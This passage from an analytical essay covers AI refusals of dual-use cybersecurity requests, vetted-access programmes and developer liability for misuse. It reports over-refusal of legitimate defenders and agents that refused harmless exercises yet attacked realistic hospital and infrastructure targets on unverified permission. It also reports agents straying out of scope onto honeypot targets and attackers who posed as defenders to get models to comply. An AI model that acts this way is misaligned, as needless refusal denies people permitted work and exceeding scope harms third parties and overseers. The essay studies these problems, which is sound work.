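About 99% of the flags fall on legitimate users. Even with a much better classifier, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the figure would be about 91%. The result depends heavily on how common misuse is, which outsiders don't know. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious and the original classifier again caught 99% of them, only half of its flags would be wrong.

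The average false positive rate across all users is a poor guide to whether defenders can rely on a model, because false positives don't fall evenly. With the same figures, 99% of legitimate requests go through. But if all 9,999 false positives fell among 20,000 requests from security professionals, the service would flag half of those professionals' requests and no other legitimate ones.

### Judging a request by its content

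If stated purposes are unreliable, a model could ignore them and judge the requested actions instead. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, each with a different introduction. All three models refused one version and carried out the other.

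Linder and colleagues want developers to score the substance of a request on five dimensions. Suppose the hospital technician asks a model to review the access policy for a cloud account and draft a version without unnecessary permissions. The risk and frequency ratings below come from Linder and colleagues, who use nearly the same request as an example. The other three ratings are based on their definitions.

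| Dimension | What it measures | Access-policy review |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would perform by complying | Almost none |
| Offensive risk | How likely and how severe the harm would be if the user had bad intentions | Negligible |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer demonstrates | Apprentice, or about one to three years' experience |
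| Defensive benefit | How far the answer could improve the security of the user or the organisation | Significant, since tighter permissions obstruct many kinds of attack |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Occasional |

A developer then decides which combinations of scores to allow. The strictest sample policy permits a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The technician's review would pass under this policy. More permissive policies use all five scores. For instance, a very simple task may be safe to allow because an attacker could find the answer with a web search.

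The scores can separate requests that a topic-based rule would treat the same way. Linder and colleagues compare two requests about making a program run automatically, one when a user logs in to Windows and the other when a Cisco network device starts up. Attackers do both to keep their access, and three established catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. But administrators often have reason to do the first, and antivirus software is likely to catch abuse of it. The second is less common, requires more expertise and is harder to detect, so it scores as riskier.

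But identical requests from the technician and the intruder would get identical scores, as they would from a classifier. Campbell and colleagues want models to infer intent from the longer conversation. Linder and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, because attackers conceal their intentions. They are surely right about claims of good intent, which anyone can make. But a user who admits to planning a crime has given the model useful information, which a rule based only on content would ignore.

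The framework also needs more work before a developer could use it. The human experts who did the scoring sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required or how often defenders performed it. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that scoring requests one at a time can miss an attack split across several. They haven't tested whether a model trained on their scores would turn away fewer defenders.

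### Judging the system under attack

An agent can often examine a system before acting on it, which gives it evidence that a chatbot lacks. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should use that evidence when deciding whether to refuse. The researchers, from the AI security company Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon University, call their proposal the Cybersecurity Refusal Framework. Under it, agents would always refuse to attack or probe systems belonging to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport. They would always help with obvious practice targets, such as the artificial websites students use in hacking competitions. For everything else, including most security work, the decision would depend on context.

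Jones and colleagues then tested eight models from American companies, running each as an agent five times on each of 20 tasks. They first put simple practice pages behind the addresses of real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused all of these tasks, although the pages were dummies. They then embedded realistic vulnerable pages in working websites from the four protected fields. This time six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused none.

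Sonnet 4.5 refused all the harmless exercises and accepted all the realistic ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that the models' responses depended on how a request was worded and little on where the models were working. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the realistic tasks, but it examined the site first in only 13 of those refusals. In 18 of 800 runs across all eight models, the agent did what the researchers wanted, which was to inspect the target, recognise what it was and refuse.

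Recognizing real targets more reliably wouldn't have solved this on its own. In another set of tasks, agents had to plan a security assessment of a real website without attacking it. When the models were later shown what they had seen of the site, seven of the eight correctly judged it to be real in at least 60% of cases, yet only two had refused any of the tasks. When the researchers asked the agents why they had gone ahead, many cited permission that nobody had verified. The 2024 models in the student competition had instead refused too often. Training a model to refuse less would have helped the students, but it wouldn't have stopped agents that were already accepting requests to attack hospitals.

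A firm rule based on setting would stop the hospital's intruder, provided the agent recognised the hospital, but it would also stop the technician who needs to test the same servers. It would deny automated security testing to small hospitals and utilities, which Meserole identified as newly attractive targets, as well as to their attackers. Jones and colleagues call their list a starting point and recognise that a blanket ban on testing live systems would make agents useless to professionals. They restrict the ban to fields where an attack could cause immediate physical harm or widespread disruption, but an undiscovered flaw is also most dangerous in those fields.

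### The laboratories' reply

OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately accept some false positives, reasoning that a missed attack may do far more harm than a refused request. They also have reason to suspect people who claim to be defenders. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches tricked models by passing off the work as legitimate defense.

The hypothetical service's classifier wrongly flags 101 legitimate requests for every malicious one it catches. If the service refuses every flagged request, the refusals are worthwhile when stopping one malicious request prevents more than 101 times the harm done by an average wrongful refusal. An attack that shuts a hospital easily passes that test if a typical wrongful refusal delays a programmer by ten minutes. But suppose nine out of ten attackers would get the same help elsewhere. Refusing a malicious request would then prevent only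 a tenth as much harm on average, so the attack would have to be about 1,010 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The case for refusing weakens further if some of the people wrongly refused are responding to a live intrusion.

The reply is therefore strongest when a model can do something that freely available tools can't, and when the result could be catastrophic. Astra's ability to build new browser exploits is an example. Linder and colleagues partly support this, noting that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of harm, while the benefits of defensive help are spread over many users. But they also say the risk is concentrated among highly capable attackers who can adapt or develop their own tools. Refusals are least likely to stop these attackers.

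Refusals should work better against attackers who lack the skill or money to find an alternative. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) lists restricted access among the barriers that have kept criminals from adopting AI, along with high costs and little incentive to change tactics. This is evidence that restrictions have had some effect. Researchers told Axios that these barriers are starting to fall, partly because open-weight models are catching up.

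The laboratories' argument is much weaker for tasks such as repairing one's own code, reading logs after a break-in or tightening access rules, because defenders may need this help urgently and attackers gain little from it. Anthropic's policy already classifies much of this work as benign, so the dispute over these tasks is mostly about how many errors the company should tolerate.

A developer may tolerate too many wrongful refusals because it is guarding against its own losses. CyberScoop reported that the Trump administration imposed the June export controls on Fable 5 because it reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Those controls took the model away from every customer, whereas Anthropic might lose only one customer by wrongly refusing an engineer. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to block doubtful requests even when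 the extra blocking does more harm than good to security as a whole.

Not everyone saw the Hugging Face incident as a reason to loosen the laboratories' defaults. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that the laboratories should "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety". OpenAI took a similar approach. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme.

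## The case for giving vetted users what others are refused

Verified access keeps strict defaults for the public and gives fuller help to people who have proved who they are and what they work on. When OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, for example, it agreed to give the company help that it would refuse a stranger. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the risk of a dual-use request depends on the user as well as on the model. A hospital technician and an intruder can send identical requests, which no classifier can tell apart, but a letter from the hospital can distinguish the technician from the intruder.

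The imaginary service whose classifier flagged 9,999 legitimate requests and 99 malicious ones could vet its users. If approved users had sent 8,000 of the flagged legitimate requests and 5 of the malicious ones, answering only those users would let the service help with about 80% of the flagged legitimate requests and still refuse about 95% of the malicious ones. These figures are invented, but supporters of vetting hope for this kind of gain. The risk is that the attackers behind those five requests would get help that the public can't.

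### From application to revocation

An applicant first proves their identity. OpenAI checks individuals automatically and compares the process to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to establish who their clients are. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial ones.

Purpose is harder to prove than identity, because a passport shows the technician's name but not whether the hospital has allowed her to test its servers. OpenAI therefore adds legal attestations, in which users formally vouch for their work, and limits on approved uses, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviews applications itself. Applicants don't always need an employer.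 Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* invites independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and bug bounty hunters (people companies pay to report flaws) to apply for its lowest tier.

Successful applicants get a level of access suited to their work. OpenAI has run its scheme under the name Daybreak since the summer, with a Blue tier for defence and a Red tier for work that resembles an attack. Anthropic's three tiers date from October, and 정 (2026) describes who each is for in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*. Google runs a similar scheme called the Fairwind Program.

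| Level | Intended users or work | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, responding to incidents | General models without the service's outer cyber blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development, advanced vulnerability research | Models trained to refuse less |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security monitoring and vulnerability analysis; open to individuals | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
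| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Simulated break-ins and attack tests | Limits on work that could cause large-scale damage |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations testing the protections of power grids, air traffic, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks | Anthropic vets new applicants together with the US government |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, healthcare providers, telecoms companies and security firms | Early access to advanced models |

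A developer can loosen a model in two ways. It can switch off the classifiers around the model, as OpenAI does for Daybreak Blue, or train a variant that refuses less, as it does for Daybreak Red. Only the second makes much difference for the riskiest requests, such as those for chained exploits or ways around a login. In OpenAI's tests on such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% by default and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red variant, completed 95.0%. An earlier variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers complained about it. Blue access matters more for simpler requests, such as the proof-of-concept exploits that Astra almost never writes by default. All of these figures measure whether a model does what someone asks, not whether that person should have been helped.

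The early cyber variants refused fewer requests than the general models but were not consistently more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as trained mainly to be more permissive. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of writing exploits but lower on ExploitBench under the standard limits. So at first, vetting mostly determined who could use capabilities that the public models already had.

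In May OpenAI compared its three levels of access on a case like the technician's. The default model would not write a program to test the published flaw. The model for approved defenders wrote one but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the top level, would do both. The technician would therefore get her program at the middle level, but she would need the top level to have the model run it on the hospital's live servers.

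Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI continues to block them from stealing passwords, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems, and Anthropic blocks its list of prohibited uses for everyone in its programme. Both companies also want to monitor what approved users do. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as more surveillance in return for models without their filters. OpenAI warns that it may restrict access to its permissive models for customers who don't let it keep any data.

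If monitoring turns up misuse, the developer can withdraw the extra access or ban the account. A ban should work better against vetted users than against the general public, because a vetted user would need a new identity to return, not just a new email address.

### A wide circle or a small one

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cyber work. Individuals could verify their identity to be blocked less often, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only programme for more permissive models. The company expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to release capable models soon, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

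InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic finished the model in April and kept it from the public. Anthropic initially offered it through Project Glasswing to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the aim was to give the defenders of widely used software "a head start". Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

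On 14 April OpenAI opened its own scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can search compiled programs for flaws. OpenAI said it wanted to make such tools as widely available as it could while preventing misuse, and that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

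Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* argues for limiting access to a small group of users because a general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. OpenAI, by contrast, judged its existing safeguards good enough to release its current models broadly.

Some of this difference came from the models rather than from principle. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 High, not Critical, but still offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a limited set of security vendors, organisations and researchers at first. Both companies restricted their most dangerous model to a few users. They disagreed more about how quickly to widen access, and about whether the company should pick its partners or set a test that anyone could try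 to pass.

Since then the two approaches have moved closer together. In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). It then let business customers scan their own code with the next model, Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its older verification programme. Security teams can apply for any of the three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*). Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new application.

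OpenAI expanded its tiers because defenders kept running into refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes this problem as common across the leading models. OpenAI opened Daybreak Red in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber. In September Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber through Fairwind, and The Hacker News reported that the company was working with more than 650 partners. Google had emphasised a light, cheap model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code, but Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that it has since begun offering vetted defenders its much larger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

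GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI rated it Critical, like Astra, and at first limited it to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of the tier due to get access within weeks. OpenAI reports that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. The security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better.

These models can find flaws. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those vulnerabilities were new. Such an exploit could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Glasswing's partners found more than 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic classed 33,000 of them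 as high-risk.

A head start helps only if people use it to fix flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has shipped fixes for many of the 81 flaws. But on 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and said that vulnerabilities were easier to find than to verify. If repairs are the bottleneck, admitting another hundred organisations that are good at finding flaws will help less than one might expect from the totals. It would be better to admit the people who maintain the affected software and help them with the repairs.

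### Testing whether an agent stays within scope

An agent may go beyond what a vetted user intended even if that user is honest. This matters more for a model that rarely refuses, because a refusal is less likely to stop it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, meaning the list of systems they are allowed to test.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether an agent stays in bounds. The test draws on the Hugging Face incident and, like the one OpenAI gave Astra for straying, combines a hard task with tempting targets nearby. The targets are honeypots, or bait, and an agent that attacks any of them has gone out of bounds, even if the attack would have helped it finish the task.

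Without added safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it added the safety instructions it uses in deployment.

The improvement is large, but even a low rate can produce violations when many agents are working. If runs are independent, a security firm that ran 1,000 such tasks at a rate of 0.07% would have about an even chance of at least one violation. The instructions should lower that risk if customers keep them in place. The test's resemblance to a real event also helps, though a model could learn to ignore this kind of bait and still commit other violations.

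The result is weak evidence about misuse, because the user sets the scope. An intruder with an approved account could list the hospital's servers as his authorised target. To stop him, OpenAI would have to notice that the hospital had never given permission, so preventing misuse still depends on vetting.

### Who decides, and who is left out

One objection to these schemes is that a private company decides which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI responds by using clear, objective criteria and automating the checks, so that no employee picks favourites. This works well for identity, but an identity document can't show whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, which matters most in security work. Relying more on judgement about purpose may make a scheme better at excluding attackers, but it also gives the company more discretion.

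Anthropic uses more of that discretion than OpenAI says it wants to. It set the security criteria for joining Glasswing. For Specialized Access, it now shares the vetting of new applicants with the US government, a public authority but not one accountable to a power company in Brazil or Poland. Still, a developer without such a scheme would also be deciding for defenders, by either refusing everyone or giving attackers the same help. The objection therefore applies more to the way companies choose users, since a rejected applicant can contest a published criterion more easily than an unexplained judgement.

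The early choices of vetted users favoured large organisations. ChatAI's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos AI Cybersecurity Model Across 15 Countries* (2026) reports that power, water and healthcare were among the sectors underrepresented in Glasswing's first round. The members named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) are mostly big banks and technology firms, such as Goldman Sachs, Cisco and NVIDIA, with a few specialists like SpecterOps.

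Supporters can reply that a small hospital benefits without joining. If a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux, every hospital that installs the update is safer. This is a good argument for widely used software, but it is much weaker for the technician's appointment system, which may come from a small supplier that no one in the scheme has reason to examine.

Another answer is to reach small organisations through the firms that already protect them. OpenAI planned in the spring to admit companies that run security for local hospitals, schools and water suppliers, according to the news digest *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber and Expands TAC Program* (2026). Anthropic has since started a programme for critical infrastructure that sends its own engineers to work on site, and OpenAI is setting up a separate group, Daybreak Red, for infrastructure defenders. Sending engineers is probably more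 useful to a hospital with no security staff, which would gain little from a powerful model that nobody there has time to use, but on-site help is much harder to offer to thousands of hospitals.

Defenders outside the United States have had some access from early on. OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes allies in April, and the roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from 15 countries, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported. Most of the world still lacks access, even though it uses much of the same at-risk software.

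### Borrowed and stolen access

Security providers could bring these models to small hospitals, but relying on them weakens the vetting because OpenAI may know a provider well but know nothing about its clients. The company acknowledges that it may know less about the user, the systems involved and the purpose of a request when customers reach its models through another company's platform, and that it may limit permissive models there.

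Anthropic tries to vet users itself. A user of a coding tool built on Claude can get a link from the tool's maker, but then applies to Anthropic through their own account. Even so, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* rules out Specialized Access by this route. The restriction makes sense for a tier meant for testing power grids and bank transfers, but it shows that Anthropic considers the indirect route less safe.

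An attacker might also skip the application and steal an approved account. OpenAI has tightened its sign-in rules several times:

- From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models needed a login that resists phishing. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system met that standard.
- From 1 September, every individual Daybreak account needed a hardware security key, a small device that the user must have in hand to sign in.
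- Since November, programs that call GPT-6 Cyber directly have by default had to do so from networks OpenAI has approved.

These measures should stop a thief who has only a password. They do less against one who has taken over a defender's computer, because that thief can wait for the real user to sign in and then send requests from an approved network. The developer then has to notice a change in how the account is used, such as work on systems its owner has never tested. Security firms are already attractive targets, and access to a model that rarely refuses makes them more attractive.

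### When the approved user is the attacker

Some approved users may misuse their access. A penetration tester with a genuine employer could attack somebody else's company at the weekend, and a foreign intelligence service could set up a security firm that does legitimate work for clients. OpenAI concedes that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, both of misuse and of agents going wrong. It accepts those risks because it thinks attackers will soon use AI on a large scale anyway and defenders have little time to prepare.

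The schemes rely on detecting misuse, while the public service relies on blocking it. A third-party summary of Mythos Preview's system card, also titled *Project Glasswing*, explains that classifiers monitored the partners' conversations for misuse but did not block them. An attacker who passed vetting could therefore have a working exploit before anyone read the alert.

On the other hand, an attacker who gets approved has given a name, may have signed a legal statement and has left a record of the work. This should deter a penetration tester, who has a career to lose and whom the police can find, but it would do little to deter an intelligence officer working behind a front company in a country that won't extradite. Verified access is therefore riskier when the extra help would be most useful to a well-funded state than when it would be most useful to amateurs and ordinary criminals. GPT-6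 Cyber can turn hundreds of kernel flaws into exploits, which is the kind of help a well-funded state would want most, so there is good reason to open that tier slowly.

Outsiders still know little about how often vetting fails. OpenAI's announcements between February and August give no count of rejected applicants, revoked accounts or misuse by approved users, and no independent audit of OpenAI's or Anthropic's admissions seems to be public. OpenAI did give GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that test AI models, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards, but this doesn't check the people allowed to use it. An auditor could test the admissions process by applying as an invented security firm and seeing which tier it reached.

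## The case for making developers liable for misuse

Suppose an intruder's ransomware costs a hospital $10 million. He is legally responsible for the full loss, but he lives in a country that won't extradite him and has already spent the money he extorted. Advocates of developer liability would let the hospital recover its loss from the company whose model wrote the ransomware, if he could get it only because the model's safeguards were weak.

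Lawyers call an attacker judgment-proof if no court can make him pay. Suing him won't compensate the hospital he attacked, and the threat of a lawsuit won't deter him. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem about terrorists, but it applies just as well to ransomware gangs.

Advocates would make the developer liable partly because it has money, but also because it knows more about the risk than anyone else. OpenAI measures how often its models resist jailbreaks, while a hospital that is attacked has no such figures and no say in which model a criminal uses. The developer can also often reduce the risk at lower cost, since one new classifier can reduce it as much as stronger defences at thousands of hospitals.

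Without liability, the developer has little financial reason to pay for that classifier. The reason, according to a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, is that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable models, while most of the risk falls on people who had no choice in the matter. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and liability shifts that cost back to the company that created the risk.

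### Suing for negligence

Negligence is legal fault for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. The hospital would have to prove four things.

The developer must have owed the hospital a **duty of care**. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whether those people are customers or strangers. The duty is much narrower for purely financial losses. A patient injured by delayed treatment would fit the general rule, but a court might see the cost of encrypted records as purely financial. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could widen the duty by borrowing from other law, such as the federal statute against hacking.

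To prove **breach**, the hospital would have to show that the developer was less careful than a reasonable company would have been. It would need evidence of a specific failure, such as the developer skipping its misuse tests or ignoring an account that its own monitors had flagged thirty times. A successful jailbreak alone wouldn't prove breach, since even careful developers expect some.

**Causation.** The attack must have depended on both the model and the developer's carelessness. If the intruder would have got the ransomware even with reasonable safeguards in place, the claim fails. The developer will also argue that the intruder's crime was an intervening cause, which may relieve it of responsibility.

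The hospital must have suffered **damage**, meaning a real loss. If it restored everything from backups within an hour, even a very careless developer would owe it little.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, give an example that meets all four requirements. A company releases a powerful model without properly checking how people could misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law. But their example assumes that the attacker could not have built or used the worm without the model, and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented this, both of which a real victim would have to prove.

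### How much care is reasonable

Judges and economists often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a precaution is required if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If a safeguard makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million attack from 6% to 1%. It reduces the expected loss by 5% of $500 million, or $25 million a year. That is more than the safeguard costs, so reasonable care requires it.

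Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million and would reduce expected losses from misuse by $25 million. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of any loss would save $2.5 million, so it won't buy the safeguard. The other $22.5 million of the benefit goes to potential victims, who have no say in the company's budget. Advocates want liability to make developers bear more of these losses, so that they have a reason to buy such safeguards.

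The answer depends on which costs and benefits the formula counts. If the safeguard also blocks $10 million worth of legitimate security work, the total burden rises to $30 million and reasonable care no longer requires the safeguard. If half the attackers it stops would succeed with another model, it saves only $12.5 million, and reasonable care again doesn't require it. The earlier disputes over false positives and alternative models would therefore continue in court as disputes about B and P.

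Juries rarely see such arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. To do that, they need something to compare the developer with.

Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most leading developers check outputs for ransomware and one does not, that developer will have to explain why. A developer that follows industry custom can still be found negligent, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Learned Hand made that point in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios even though few of their competitors carried them.

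A developer's published policy can also be evidence of negligence. For example, a developer might prohibit ransomware in its policy, as Anthropic does, but switch off its ransomware classifier to save computing power. A hospital suing over a resulting attack could use the policy to show that the company had foreseen the danger and thought the safeguard practical. Breaking its own policy wouldn't automatically make the company negligent, since it may have promised more than reasonable care requires. If courts treated every promise as a legal minimum, lawyers would advise developers to promise less.

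AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut under which certification by a state-approved body would help a developer in court without fully shielding it from liability. The essay warns that developers in such schemes would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, giving the certifiers a reason to be lenient.

### Strict liability and defective products

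Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. The hospital would still have to prove that the model caused its loss, but not that the developer breached a duty of care.

One kind of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts ask how large the risk is, how much of it remains after reasonable care, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals.

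Courts would probably resist, because they generally don't apply this rule to people who sell dangerous things, only to people who use them. In a 1985 gun case, for instance, Oregon's highest court said that the danger must lie in the activity itself and not in improper use. Many courts also exclude activities in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects more and more companies to develop models with dangerous abilities.

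Product liability is more promising. It makes commercial sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, including products with defective designs. Under one of California's tests, the hospital would have to prove that the model's design was a substantial factor in its loss. The developer would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, taking into account the feasibility and cost of a safer design. This weighing is close to the Hand formula, but the developer carries the burden of proof, which helps a plaintiff with no inside knowledge of the company.

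Courts have not settled whether a language model counts as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts mostly seemed not to treat software as one. In a 2025 suit against Character Technologies, a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product, and Ramakrishnan cites other recent rulings that treat apps and parts of social media platforms the same way.

Even if courts agree, product liability would miss several routes to misuse. It covers sales and other commercial distribution, so it wouldn't apply if someone stole a model from a careless developer, and it probably wouldn't apply to an open-weight model released without a commercial motive. It also fits badly when the model works as designed but the company's staff make a mistake, such as approving the intruder for verified access without checking his story. Negligence covers all of these cases, which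 is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it.

| Claim | What the hospital must show about the developer | Main difficulty in a misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Proving that better care would have stopped the attack |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | It did something unusual that stays very risky even with care | Courts rarely apply the rule to sellers |
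| Product liability | It sold a model with a defective design | Software may not be a product, and careless vetting is not a design defect |

Strict liability doesn't always give developers a stronger incentive to take precautions than negligence does. In the Hand example, a strictly liable developer that buys the safeguard still pays for the attacks that get through, so it saves $25 million in expected damages. Under an accurately applied negligence rule, buying the safeguard frees the developer from liability and saves it the full $30 million. If the safeguard costs $20 million, a strictly liable developer buys it only if it expects to pay at least 80% of the damages it owes, while the threshold for a developer facing negligence claims is about 67%.

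### Benefits the developer doesn't capture

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers bear all the costs of their models when they collect only part of the benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, and he doubts that any court would accept that.

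The problem is worse for dual-use requests. Suppose a model writes test programs for published flaws, which saves defenders $30 million a year, helps attackers do $10 million of damage and earns the developer $2 million. Everyone together is $20 million better off. But a strictly liable developer would pay $10 million to earn $2 million, so it would refuse all such requests, including the hospital technician's. Under negligence, a court that counted the benefit to defenders would find the help reasonable, and the developer could keep offering it.

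Some defenders of strict liability reply that governments should subsidise AI's wider benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about any particular request, because the developer would keep the subsidy and still avoid the damages by refusing. The government would have to pay for specific kinds of help in specific circumstances. An agency would be unlikely to get those prices right, because it would need to know the value of the technician's test program and millions of other things.

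A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for exceptionally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which abilities qualify. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own might, but he finds it less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. He thinks any sensible answer would depend on how risky and how justified the release was, which is already the test for negligence. He also thinks that once powerful hacking tools are widely available, releasing another open-weight model may help defenders more than attackers.

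This is a good argument against letting judges draw the line, but a weaker one against letting a legislature draw it, since developers already draw their own. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, describes the kind of ability a narrow rule would target. Under such a rule, though, a company would have a strong financial reason not to rate its own model Critical.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and lead author of the insurance report, defends strict liability on a different ground. He argues that a negligence claim requires showing that the developer failed to take a precaution, and that some dangers come from model behaviour nobody can yet predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too dangerous for anyone to use. The same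 reasoning would apply to a developer that released a model knowing its safeguards couldn't contain the model's hacking ability.

Ramakrishnan rejects as indefensible the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he leaves open how far their duty should extend. He also concedes that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could make developers too cautious even under a negligence standard, and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early. Early dismissals would protect useful releases, but they could also end the hospital's case before its lawyers had seen the developer's test results and internal messages, which would hold most of the evidence of carelessness.

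The earlier Lawfare article, which Ramakrishnan co-wrote, is more favorable to strict liability. It raises the concern that negligence law discourages companies from investigating risks, because the records might help a plaintiff, and it lists strict liability as a possible remedy. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought strict liability might make the problem worse. A strictly liable company gets no credit for diligence, so evidence that its model causes harm can only cost it money.

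His view of liability as a whole has also changed. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law, the law of civil wrongs that covers all these claims, was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now says that they are appearing, and that liability needs to be supported by rules that apply before harm occurs.

### Proving that the model made the difference

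The hospital may never find out that the intruder used a model, because ransomware doesn't show who or what wrote it and the intruder won't tell. If he used a commercial service, the developer may have records of the conversation, but the hospital must first know which developer to sue. If he ran an open-weight model on his own machine, there may be no records at all.

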